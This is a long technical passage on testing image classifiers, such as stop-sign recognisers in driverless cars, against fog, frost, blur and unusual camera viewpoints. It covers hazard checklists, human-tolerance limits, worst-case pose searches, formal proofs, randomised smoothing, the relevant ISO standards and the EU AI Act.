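Ceccarelli and Secci then fed 17 of the altered versions to a simulated car that steered by a single camera. In 150 trips with clean pictures it had four collisions, and with one dead pixel it had five. With a completely black picture it still finished some trips along straight roads, because it drove straight ahead and nothing was in the way. Those trips would count as successes if the pass mark were based only on completed trips.

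### Cutting the list down

Most entries in a general checklist are irrelevant to any one system. Zendel and colleagues recommend first writing down the task and the surroundings, then crossing out the entries that cannot apply. For a vehicle, the operational design domain describes the surroundings. Suppose the car in the stop-sign example runs a daytime service in a northern port.

| Condition | Does it occur there? | Decision |
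|---|---|---|
| Fog with visibility of 100 to 1,000 metres | Yes | Test the classifier |
| Fog with visibility under 100 metres | Yes, but the car may not drive in it | Test whether the car stops |
| Ice on the lens | Yes, in winter | Test the classifier |
| Flickering street lamps at night | Not during the hours of service | Leave out and record why |

The second row is the easiest to get wrong, because a car can still meet conditions that have been excluded. For example, a car that isn't meant to drive in dense fog can set out in clear air and meet a fog bank ten minutes later. An exclusion is therefore safe only if the car or its operator can tell that the limit has been crossed.

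Schnitzer and colleagues derived six groups of test conditions from the operational design domain of a driverless train, for the part of the system that marks the track in each camera picture. The groups are: sensor noise; difficult lighting; dirt, droplets and defects on the lens; bad weather; partial occlusion; and geometric changes. A train that runs outdoors needs to be tested against fog, but a vehicle that never leaves a factory hall usually would not.

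They left out deliberate attacks on the classifier because the chance of one was close to zero in the system's risk analysis. A team of experts has to approve the written argument for such an omission. The rule is sensible, but an estimate of what attackers will do seems to me much less reliable than an estimate of how often it rains, so someone should review it regularly.

Computed corruptions also cannot reproduce many of the hazards that remain on a list. Hu and colleagues started with a version of the checklist that had 1,470 rows and kept 954, dropping those about the algorithm, the number of cameras and timing, which a change to a single picture cannot represent. They then examined 50 ready-made image alterations, including those of ImageNet-C. Of these, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of the 45 could vary continuously. Keeping only one alteration per hazard left eight: changes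 to the red, green and blue values, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. Eight alterations cannot cover 954 rows, so a developer who follows the checklist will also need new photographs or a simulator.

### Setting the range: from visibility to contrast

Weather services report fog as visibility in metres, but a classifier receives only pixels. The fog formula in the previous section connects the two. It gives the share of an object's light that reaches the camera as $t = e^{-\beta d}$, where *d* is the distance and *β* the thickness of the fog. A common definition of visibility *V* is the distance at which a dark object seen against the sky keeps 2% of its contrast. Solving $e^{-\beta V} = 0.02$ gives

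$$\beta = \frac{-\ln 0.02}{V} = \frac{3.912}{V}$$

If visibility is 100 metres, *β* is 0.0391 per metre. For a sign 50 metres away, *t* is $e^{-1.956}$, or 0.14.

Suppose that, on a scale of light from 0 to 255, the sign's white letters measure 200, its red background 60 and the fog 180. The letters appear as 0.14 × 200 + 0.86 × 180, which is about 183, and the background as about 163. The difference between them shrinks from 140 to about 20. The fog adds the same amount of light to both, so the added light cancels out when you subtract one from the other, and the sign keeps 14% of its original contrast.

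The same calculation for other distances covers the whole range in the stop-sign property.

| Visibility | Contrast kept at 26 m | At 50 m | At 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 90% | 82% | 79% |
| 500 m | 82% | 68% | 63% |
| 200 m | 60% | 38% | 31% |
| 100 m | 36% | 14% | 10% |

At a viewing distance of 50 metres, reducing visibility from 1,000 to 500 metres lowers contrast by about 15 percentage points. Reducing it from 200 to 100 metres lowers contrast by 23 points, although the step is much smaller in metres. Test points at equal intervals of visibility would therefore cluster where contrast changes little. A tester should choose them at equal steps of contrast, or at least place more of them at low visibility.

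The formula also works backwards. If trials showed that a classifier needs 20% of the original contrast, it could read a sign at 60 metres only when visibility is at least

$$V = \frac{3.912 \times 60}{\ln(1/0.20)} \approx 146 \text{ metres}$$

For signs 26 metres away, 63 metres of visibility would be enough. The developer could raise the minimum visibility in the operational design domain from 100 to 146 metres, improve the classifier, or drop the claim for the most distant signs.

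The result depends on details that a test report has to state. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which 5% of contrast remains, instead of 2%, which changes the constant in the formula from 3.912 to 2.996. Under that definition, the sign at 50 metres keeps 22% of its contrast in "100-metre" fog, not 14%. Pixel values in ordinary image files also aren't proportional to light, so software must convert them to values that are before it adds fog, then convert them back. The formula applies only to uniform fog in daylight. It doesn't hold at night, when a car's headlamps light up the fog in front of it.

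### Setting the pass mark: what people can still see

The contrast calculation shows how much of the sign remains visible, but not how much a classifier should need to recognize it. Hu and colleagues base that requirement on the human-tolerated range, which is the range of changes that don't affect human recognition.

They needed a measure of change that works for frost and blur alike. The settings of the software will not do, because the same increase in brightness can rescue a dark picture and wash out a pale one. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visible information in the original survives. A VIF of 1 means no loss, and a value above 1 means that the picture has improved. Their measure of visual change is

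$$\Delta_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if people cannot see the change, or if VIF} > 1 \\ 1 - \text{VIF} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A second formula, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, determines whether people can see the change at all.

The limits came from the experiment with about 2,000 participants. For each of the eight alterations, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures and collected five answers for every picture, for a total of 80,000 answers.

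Each alteration has two limits, one for the accuracy requirement (correctness-preservation) and one for the label-consistency requirement (prediction-preservation). The second requirement compares consistency across the whole range of changes with consistency under the slightest changes. It doesn't use unaltered pictures as the baseline because comparing a picture's label with itself always gives perfect consistency, which no classifier could match on altered pictures. The table gives the limits for five of the alterations on ImageNet photographs.

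| Alteration | Limit for correctness | Limit for stable predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |

People tolerated defocus blur almost to the end of the scale but colour jitter only about halfway, so even a measure designed around human vision isn't comparable across different alterations. This makes it hard to avoid running a separate experiment for each one. When the researchers recalculated the limits from random subsets with 60% of the images, the curves did not differ significantly, so the limits carry over to new pictures of the same kind.

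The severities in ImageNet-C, the standard list, do not match these limits. Its pictures stop short of what people can tolerate for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, and go beyond it for brightness. A classifier can therefore pass all five severities of frost without being tested on heavier frost that a person could still see through.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 classifiers, and none met either requirement with 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10's small images, the worst classifier lost 8 percentage points of accuracy under contrast changes that people tolerate. On ImageNet photographs, the losses were about half a point or less, and several classifiers came very close to meeting the stability requirement.

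Those tiny losses are hard to interpret because the task was to tell cars from everything else, and the accuracy figure includes every correct "not car". If only a few of the test pictures showed cars, a classifier could miss a good share of them and still score above 99%. A developer who uses this method should report missed cars separately.

Testing for stability revealed a weakness that accuracy had not shown in one CIFAR-10 classifier, listed as RLATAugMixNoJSD. Under JPEG compression, it came second of seven on both the standard benchmark and correctness-preservation, but last on prediction-preservation. Its stability was 6 points below its target, compared with 2 points for the best classifier. When a camera sees the same sign in frame after frame, a label that keeps changing can be a fault even if it is right most of the time. ImageNet classifiers showed a similar reversal under Gaussian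 noise, but the differences were about a tenth of a point and may well be due to chance.

### Incomplete lists, combined conditions and human limits

Nobody can show that a checklist is complete. Zendel and colleagues say that theirs is not final, and some cells in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* contain only the word "MISSING", such as the one that combines the colour of a light source with the guide word "slower". Covering 90% of a list therefore means covering 90% of what some experts thought of. Schnitzer and colleagues accept this and add a separate search for unknown conditions that make the train's classifier fail, with its own pass mark.

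Trials in service can limit how often conditions missing from the list might cause failures. If a car drives *n* representative hours without such a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. After 3,000 hours without one, that limit is one failure in 1,000 hours. A fleet that drives thousands of hours a day could still have several such failures daily, so the developer has to keep adding to the list after the system goes into use.

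Combinations are a bigger practical problem. The 289 hazards relevant to stereo vision form 41,616 pairs and almost four million groups of three. Severity levels multiply the number further. Just six conditions with five levels each can combine in 15,625 ways. A partial remedy from software testing is to choose 25 of those combinations so that every pair of levels from two different conditions appears at least once. This finds failures that two conditions cause together, but it can miss one that requires a low sun, a wet road and a scratched lens together. The operational design domain also reduces the number of combinations to test, because some, such as heavy snow in a heatwave, do not occur.

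Basing test limits on human eyesight also has problems. People fail in dense fog too, so such a limit would allow a machine to fail where the danger is greatest. If a car is travelling too fast to stop for a sign that neither its driver nor its camera can make out, the car should go slower, but comparing the camera with human vision won't show this. In other jobs, machines are used because people are not good enough, or the organisation sets limits in another way, as border agencies do with quality rules for face images.

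The standard can also be too strict. Suppose people recognise 95% of cars with or without frost, while a classifier recognises 99.5% without it and 99% with it. The classifier fails correctness-preservation, although it is more accurate than people in both cases. The limits also depend partly on the number of participants in the experiment. With more participants, a statistical test detects smaller drops in human performance, so the limit would be lower even if people saw equally well.

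I think the range of alterations that humans tolerate should set only the minimum range of a test, and the pass mark should still depend on the harm an error would do where the system is used. Hu and colleagues gave all settings of an alteration equal weight, but they note that heavy snow may matter less for cars in the tropics.

### What the standards and the AI Act require

Three sets of international standards and one European law bear on these choices. The table gives their status in October 2026.

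| Document | Status | What it requires or provides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks | Part 1 (overview) dates from 2021 and part 2 (formal methods) from 2023; part 3 (statistical methods) went out as a draft in December 2025 | Ways to state a robustness goal and to check it by proof, statistics or trials |
| ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles | In force since June 2022; replaced a preliminary version from 2019 | A search for conditions that make a fault-free function dangerous, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
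| ISO 34503, on operational design domains for automated driving | In force since August 2023 | A common structure for describing scenery, environmental conditions and moving road users |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Law since August 2024; duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a high-risk system's life |

ISO 21448 comes closest to the method in this section. It concerns failures in which nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot see through the glare of a low sun. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers broken electronics, such as a dead pixel. A developer needs a list of each kind of failure. ISO 21448 also distinguishes known dangerous scenarios from unknown ones and requires work to reduce both, which is how Schnitzer and colleagues deal with incomplete lists. ISO 34503 helps with the earlier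 step of describing the domain, because two companies that describe fog, rain and light under the same headings can compare their domains.

Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 covers mathematical proofs that a network's output stays stable across a defined set of inputs. Such a proof is stronger than any number of test images, but only for the inputs the developer has been able to define, and real fog is harder to define mathematically than a change in brightness.

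Article 15 also requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by its surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against inputs designed to cause a mistake. A provider that left attacks off its list, as was done for the train, would have to show that this decision suits the new system.

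The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Neither Article 15 nor the standards set a minimum accuracy for fog, frost or a dirty lens, so the developer has to choose one and justify it. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval rules. The European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it adds AI provisions to those rules.

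## The worst case of camera position, light and blur

Once a developer has derived a range of conditions from the place of use, a tester still has to choose which points in it to test, since a range of camera angles, for example, contains infinitely many. The tester can sample the range, by trying points at random or at fixed steps and averaging the results, or search it, by using the classifier's scores to look for the point where it does worst. The argument for searching is that a failure confined to a tiny part of the range can still occur on every journey.

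In an invented example, a stop sign stands 4 metres to the side of a car's path and faces straight down the road. From *d* metres away, the camera sees it at an angle of arctan(4/*d*), which is about 4° at 60 metres and 9° at 26 metres. The classifier recognises the sign in 99% of images at nearly all angles, but in only 10% of images taken at angles between 6° and 8°.

| How the tester measures accuracy | Result |
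|---|---|
| Pictures taken every 5° from −60° to 60° | 99% |
| Average over all angles from −60° to 60° | 97.5% |
| Average over all distances from 26 to 60 metres on this road | 74% |
| Lowest accuracy at any angle | 10% |

Every car passes through the band of angles where the classifier fails between 38 and 28 metres from the sign, just before it has to brake. Pictures taken every 5° miss this band, and it barely changes the average over all angles. Averaging over distances reveals the problem, but only because the tester knew where the sign stood, which a search does not require. The car might still stop if its software kept the label from earlier frames, but the classifier would have failed.

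### Searching with a rendered object

Moving a real camera through thousands of positions for every object is impractical, so researchers use a renderer, a program that draws a three-dimensional model from any position. Six numbers describe the object's pose: three rotations (yaw, pitch and roll) and three shifts (sideways, up or down, and in depth). More numbers can describe the direction and strength of the light.

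Write *v* for these settings, *R(v)* for the rendered picture and *y* for the right label. The loss *L* is a number that rises as the classifier's score for the right label falls. The search looks for

$$v^{*} = \arg\max_{v \in V} L\big(f(R(v)),\,y\big)$$

where *V* is the permitted range. The program starts from some pose and changes one setting by a tiny amount *h*, half up and half down, to see which way the loss rises:

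$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} \approx \frac{L(v_i + h/2) - L(v_i - h/2)}{h}$$

After doing this for every setting, the search moves them all a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then repeats. With six settings, each step takes twelve renderings. The search can get stuck on a local peak, so it has to restart from several poses.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects from traffic scenes, such as school buses and traffic lights. To check that Inception-v3, a Google network, could recognise the renderings, they first tested it on 36 ordinary views of each object. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 77% on ImageNet photographs. On random poses, its accuracy for the median object was only 3.09%.

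That figure does not estimate accuracy on any road, because the random poses included upside-down buses and objects so far away that they looked small. In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers took poses that the network had recognised and changed one setting at a time to random values. The table gives medians.

| Setting changed | Share of changes that caused a failure | Smallest change that caused one |
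|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% in the object's apparent size |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Sideways | 42% | 2 pixels |

Even these results probably exaggerate the danger to a car, because the starting poses came from the random trials and many may already have been unusual. A bus seen squarely from the front would presumably have to turn further before the classifier misidentified it.

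When the researchers searched for a pose that would produce a particular wrong label, random search had a median success rate of 78%, compared with 92% for a search guided by the loss.

They also tried three strengths of light, always from directly above. Accuracy typically differed by no more than 2.29 percentage points between them. This reveals little about the effect of light, because accuracy was already so close to zero that weaker light could hardly lower it. A proper test would start from a pose in which the classifier identifies the object correctly and then move the lamp.

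Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence, 75.5% also fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, which suggests that the models share a weakness. The same poses fooled AlexNet, a 2012 network, in 99.9% of cases, but this is weaker evidence because AlexNet also got 99.67% of random poses wrong.

Training on the bad poses helped mainly with the objects used in that training. AlexNet's error rate on random poses fell from 99.67% to 6.7% for those 30 objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% for seven objects held out of it. The network had apparently learned what the 30 objects look like from all sides, without learning much about rotation in general.

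### Searching for bad regions around real objects

The early method needed a detailed digital model of each object, and a single bad viewpoint is hard to reproduce with a real camera. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) dealt with both problems in *ViewFool*. They took 100 pictures of each object and trained a neural radiance field on them, a small network that stores the colour and density at every point in space. A program can then draw the object from positions where no picture was taken.

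Instead of one viewpoint, they searched for a whole cloud of them, described by a bell curve *p(v)* over the six settings:

$$\max_{p(v)} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(v)}\big[L(f(R(v)),\,y)\big] + \lambda\,H(p(v))$$

The first term is higher for viewpoints that confuse the classifier. *H* is the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution of viewpoints is, and *λ* is the weight given to it. At each of 100 steps, the program drew 50 viewpoints from the distribution, rendered them, and shifted the distribution towards those with a high loss. The standard deviation in yaw was 21.6° with *λ* at 0.01 and 4.6° with *λ* at 0. ResNet-50 still misclassified 89% of the pictures drawn from the wider distribution, so the bad viewpoints formed broad regions around many objects.

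The search covered a full circle of yaw, up to 30° of pitch either way and small shifts of the camera. ResNet-50 mislabelled 54% of pictures from random viewpoints in this range. At the centre of the cloud of viewpoints that the search found, it mislabelled 98 of 100 objects. When the search could move the camera but not rotate it, that number fell to 67.

Dong and colleagues collected 10,000 of these renderings in a test set called ImageNet-V and ran 40 classifiers on it. Most scored 70 to 80% on ordinary views, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. AugMix and DeepAugment, which help against the corruptions in ImageNet-C, did poorly here, so a classifier that does well on standard corruptions still needs a viewpoint test. The search targeted ResNet-50, so the other classifiers may do even worse on viewpoints chosen to fool them.

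Searching for bad camera positions around one object took 8 hours on one graphics processor. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, cut this to 3 minutes with a faster renderer and a mixture of bell curves, which can cover separate regions of bad positions in one search. They also compared searching with random sampling on four classifiers. The search figures here are for a single bell curve.

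| Classifier | Wrong at random viewpoints | Wrong at viewpoints found by search |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 92% |
| DeiT-B | 32% | 81% |
| Swin-B | 20% | 74% |

This is some of the best evidence for searching for bad viewpoints instead of only sampling at random. Random viewpoints reveal most of the problems with a weak classifier, but they would suggest that Swin-B is fairly sound, even though a search still finds bad viewpoints easily. If this pattern holds, the case for searching gets stronger as classifiers improve.

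The search also produces useful training pictures. After extra training on them, ResNet-50 scored 60% on the viewpoints that the new search found, compared with 34% after extra training on pictures from random viewpoints. Training on the search's pictures did not lower its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The benefit was smaller on photographs from unusual angles, with accuracy rising only from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, a collection of such photographs of household objects.

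### Newer models

Most of those classifiers are now old, but Ruan and colleagues also tested early vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. The largest BLIP-2 model scored 84% on ordinary renderings and 58% on ImageNet-V+, a set of about 100,000 pictures from bad viewpoints. A large version of CLIP scored 76% and 48% on the same two sets.

By 2024, at least one model nearly matched people at recognizing objects in unusual poses. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models pictures of 51 kinds of object and offered two labels for each. People with unlimited time chose correctly for 98.9% of the rotated objects, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for 97.7%. The best of five networks built only for vision scored 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The test was harder for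 networks because nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones another network had got wrong, but the best vision network scored only 82% on the rest.

When people saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects dropped towards that of the networks. The range of camera angles that people can tolerate therefore depends heavily on viewing time, and a limit based on brief glimpses would be too lenient for an unhurried task.

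Gemini may still do badly in narrow ranges of poses, since its score rests on fewer than 100 rotated pictures and nobody chose the poses to make it fail. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from related tasks. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) measured how well general-purpose vision models mark out objects such as sinks and microwaves. Results usually worsened as the camera moved away from the reference views. DINOv3 held up well, while SigLIP2 deteriorated sharply on microwaves beyond 45°. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could judge from pictures how far a task had progressed. Most did substantially worse when the camera angle changed, especially the small and medium-sized ones. Neither paper tested classification or searched for a worst case, so they show that viewpoint still affects current models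 but not how badly a current classifier can fail.

### Proving that a range contains no failure

A search that finds no failures may have missed them by testing the wrong points. Ruling out failures requires a proof that covers every point in the range. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 deals with proofs of this kind.

Brightness is the easiest condition to start with. Imagine a tiny classifier that looks at two pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and answers "stop sign" whenever this margin is above zero:

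$$m = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.9$$

A picture with $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.3$ has a margin of 0.6. The tester wants to know whether the label stays the same under every brightness change of up to 0.15 in either direction.

A change in brightness adds the same amount *b* to both pixels. A crude proof ignores this and treats the pixels separately. The first could then drop from 0.7 to 0.55 while the second rises from 0.3 to 0.45, which gives a margin of −0.15, so the proof fails. Substituting $0.7 + b$ and $0.3 + b$ instead gives a margin of $m = 0.6 + b$, which is never below 0.45, so the label is safe. A good verification program therefore carries each quantity through the network as a formula in *b*.

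Real networks also contain steps whose graphs bend, such as the common one that replaces every negative number with zero. If an internal quantity *z* could lie anywhere between −1 and 2, the program can enclose this graph between two straight lines, zero below and $2(z+1)/3$ above. At *z* = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line allows values up to about 0.67. This excess builds up from layer to layer, and in a large network the final bounds may be too wide to show whether the classifier's answer can change.

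The program can tighten the bounds by splitting the range into pieces and running a separate proof for each. This works well for one setting but takes much more computation with several. Splitting each of six pose settings into ten pieces would require a million proofs for a single picture.

Some kinds of blur are as easy to handle as brightness because the pixel value is also linear in the strength of the change. At blur strength $s$, a pixel's value is $(1-s)x + s\bar{x}$, where $x$ is the original pixel and $\bar{x}$ is the fully blurred one.

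Rotating a flat picture is harder. Each new pixel is a blend of neighbouring pixels in the original, and the blend changes with the angle. The program can compute the pixel at regularly spaced angles and add an allowance for the angles in between. If a pixel can change by at most 0.02 per degree and the program checks every half degree, every angle is within a quarter of a degree of a checked one, so an allowance of 0.005 is enough.

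Published proofs of this kind often concern small images. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, devotes a chapter to guarantees against real-world changes and reports how long the proofs took on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32. ImageNet classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224, which have 49 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10.

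### Guarantees from random samples

Randomised smoothing avoids the growing slack because it uses only the network's outputs. The tester draws many random settings around a starting point, runs the classifier on each resulting picture and takes the most common label as the answer. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network.

Suppose the settings come from a bell curve of width *σ*, and a share *p* of them (more than half) produces the label "stop sign". If the starting point moves by a distance *r*, the old and new bell curves still largely overlap. Even in the least favourable case, the share of "stop sign" answers stays at or above

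$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That share stays above one half, and the label therefore cannot change, as long as

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Ruan and colleagues applied this to camera position in a method called ViewRS. They rendered each object from 1,000 random viewpoints around an ordinary one, with *σ* at 0.1. If the classifier labelled 900 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, *p* might still be below 90%, because the sample could have been lucky. Allowing a one in 1,000 chance of error, the tester could assume only that *p* was at least about 87%, which gives a guaranteed radius of about 0.11. Even if all 1,000 pictures got the right label, the radius would be only about 0.25.

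A radius of 0.1 corresponds to 3°, 7° or 18°, depending on which way the camera turns. The radius limits the combined change in all six settings, so a camera that turned by the full 18° could not move in any other way. The table gives the average radius and the share of test objects with a certified correct label, before and after training on bad viewpoints.

| Classifier | Radius before | Radius after | Certified before | Certified after |
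|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.105 | 0.150 | 41% | 77% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.167 | 0.201 | 78% | 94% |
| Swin-B | 0.184 | 0.193 | 85% | 90% |

These networks are full-sized, but the guaranteed ranges are small compared with the full circle of yaw in which searches find failures. A wider bell curve would include more difficult viewpoints and make the vote less decisive.

The guarantee is also hard to use outside the laboratory. To take the vote, ViewRS needs renderings of the object from nearby viewpoints, which require a three-dimensional model. It can therefore certify a result on a test object, but it cannot protect a car approaching an unknown sign, because the car has no model of the sign.

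Smoothing over brightness has no such problem, because software can brighten or darken the camera's picture 1,000 times. But if one run of the network takes 5 milliseconds, 1,000 runs in sequence take 5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres. Running them in parallel is faster but requires more hardware.

The mathematics is also simpler for brightness, because two changes in a row add up to one larger change, except where pixels reach pure black or white. Two Gaussian blurs combine into one stronger blur. Rotating a flat picture twice does not give exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by the total angle, so a guarantee for rotation must allow for the difference.

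### Rare failures, imperfect renderings and changes outside the model

Critics of worst-case testing can point out that upside-down school buses are rare, so they add little to expected harm. A developer who spends a month on overturned buses might have prevented more accidents by improving the classifier's performance in drizzle.

Testers can partly solve this by using the operational design domain to limit the search to angles from which the car will see the sign. Some limit is necessary anyway, because an unlimited search would end with the sign edge-on. A flat stop sign seen 80° from head-on keeps only 17% of its width, and at 90° only its metal edge is visible. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examines accidental viewpoints of this kind, such as a painting seen from an angle that hides its structure.

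The amount of use also matters, because a large fleet can encounter even a rare combination of angle and light every day. The failures were also not always rare within the range, since random viewpoints alone fooled ResNet-50 more than half the time.

A compromise is to ignore a small share of the range, such as the worst 1%, and report the lowest accuracy in the rest. This keeps one unusual viewpoint from deciding the result, but the tester again has to say how common each condition is. Robey's thesis includes a chapter on training classifiers with a similar balance between average and worst-case performance. In the stop-sign example, the bad band covers less than 2% of the angles from −60° to 60° but 28% of the distances from which the car has to recognise the sign. A test that ignored the worst 5% would therefore miss the band when varying the angle but catch it when varying the distance.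 It seems more useful to report the lowest accuracy together with the width of the region that fails, because someone who knows the road can then judge how often a car will enter that region.

Using rendered images is another weakness of these tests, because a classifier may fail due to a flaw in the rendering rather than the viewpoint. To check this, Dong and colleagues re-rendered the worst viewpoints from the original digital models. The share of objects that fooled ResNet-50 fell from 98% to 91%, so flaws in the radiance fields explained only a little of the effect. They also filmed eight real objects with a phone, moving it around the viewpoints that the search had found. The network mislabelled between 81 and 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects, but recognised the eighth, an orange, in every frame.

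Eight objects, mostly on white paper, are a small sample. But the method suggests a sensible way to divide the work, using the search to pick a few viewpoints and a photographer to confirm them. The next section discusses how far simulated pictures can replace photographs in general.

A guarantee covers only the changes that someone has specified. A proof that the label survives every uniform change in brightness does not cover a hard shadow across half the sign, let alone a sticker designed to mislead the classifier. Separate proofs for brightness and blur also do not cover a picture that is both dark and blurred. A developer who expects both at once has to include both settings in one proof and check the extra pieces that this creates.

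## Photographs taken in real conditions against simulated ones

Searches, proofs and lists of corruptions cover only the changes that somebody has programmed. Real fog has more effects than most programs simulate. It wets the lens, softens shadows and makes the camera use a longer exposure, while drivers switch on their lights and pedestrians put their hoods up. If a simulation leaves out the wet lens, testing with it cannot show whether a wet lens affects the classifier.

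Researchers who trust only real photographs can also argue that a robustness claim about a car concerns pictures from the car's own camera, so a score in simulated fog is useful only if it predicts the score in real fog. Checking that requires photographs of real fog. Simulation may reduce the number of photographs a tester needs, but some will always be necessary. Testers can't rely on the name of a corruption instead. Becker and colleagues compared two programs that produce "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5 and found that the same level meant a different amount of blur in each.

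How accurately a simulated test must predict real performance depends on its use. A developer choosing between two classifiers only needs the test to rank them correctly. To show that a classifier recognises 98% of stop signs in fog, the developer needs the simulated accuracy to be close to the real accuracy, which is much harder to achieve.

### Household objects in unexpected places

People who post photographs online mostly show objects the usual way up and in the usual room, and a classifier can rely on that habit. To remove this advantage, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 online workers to photograph objects in their own homes for *ObjectNet*. Software randomly picked one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, and an animated box on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object. The dataset has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, and its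 rules forbid training on them.

Six networks from 2012 to 2018 performed 40 to 45% worse on these photographs than on ImageNet, on the 113 kinds of object found in both sets. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap stayed large. The photographs were easy in other respects, since most objects were centred, with little or nothing in front of them.

ObjectNet is good evidence that scores on web photographs overstate a classifier's accuracy. But it controls rotation too coarsely to replace a search for viewpoints that cause errors. Workers matched the requested rotation only to within about 20°, whereas Alcorn and colleagues found that a turn of 8° could make a network fail.

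### Separating robustness from accuracy

By 2020 developers had many training methods that raised scores on simulated corruptions. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether those methods also helped on unaltered photographs. They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. The real photographs included ObjectNet, video frames, and ImageNetV2, a newer set that some of the same researchers had helped to gather by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

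As with scores on ImageNet-C, a higher score on new photographs may only reflect better clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what an ordinary classifier of the same clean accuracy would reach:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is a classifier's accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the changed one, and $\beta(x)$ is the expected accuracy on the changed set for an ordinary classifier that scores $x$ on the standard one. The function $\beta$ comes from a line fitted to the results of 78 classifiers trained without any special method. Each accuracy $a$ was first converted to $\ln(a/(1-a))$, which keeps the predictions between 0 and 100%.

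In a hypothetical example, ordinary classifiers that score 76% on clean photographs score 60% in real fog, and those that score 82% on clean photographs score 68% in fog. A new training method raises one classifier's accuracy from 76% to 82% on clean photographs and from 60% to 70% in fog. Eight of the ten points gained in fog are expected from its higher clean accuracy, and the other two are its effective robustness.

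Taori and colleagues call the full ten points relative robustness and recommend checking both figures, because a training method can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, networks given adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to fool the network, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without adversarial training.

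Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well. Few training methods gave a classifier effective robustness, which is accuracy on a shifted test set above what clean accuracy predicts. Among classifiers with non-standard training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Brightness and Gaussian blur predicted results on new photographs better than most corruptions did, but training on those two gave little effective robustness.

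The 0.24 shows only that robustness to corruptions does little to help a classifier on new everyday photographs, which are what ImageNetV2 contains. The study had no test set of real fog or snow, so it leaves open whether robustness to simulated fog helps in real fog.

### A thousand blurry photographs

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* by comparing networks' errors on real blurry photographs with their errors on the four kinds of simulated blur in ImageNet-C. They collected 1,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object by searching Flickr for the objects' names together with the word "blurry". The table shows results for six of their versions of ResNet-50.

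| Training | Error on clean images (%) | Error on simulated blur (%) | Error on real blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| First on ten times more labelled images | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |

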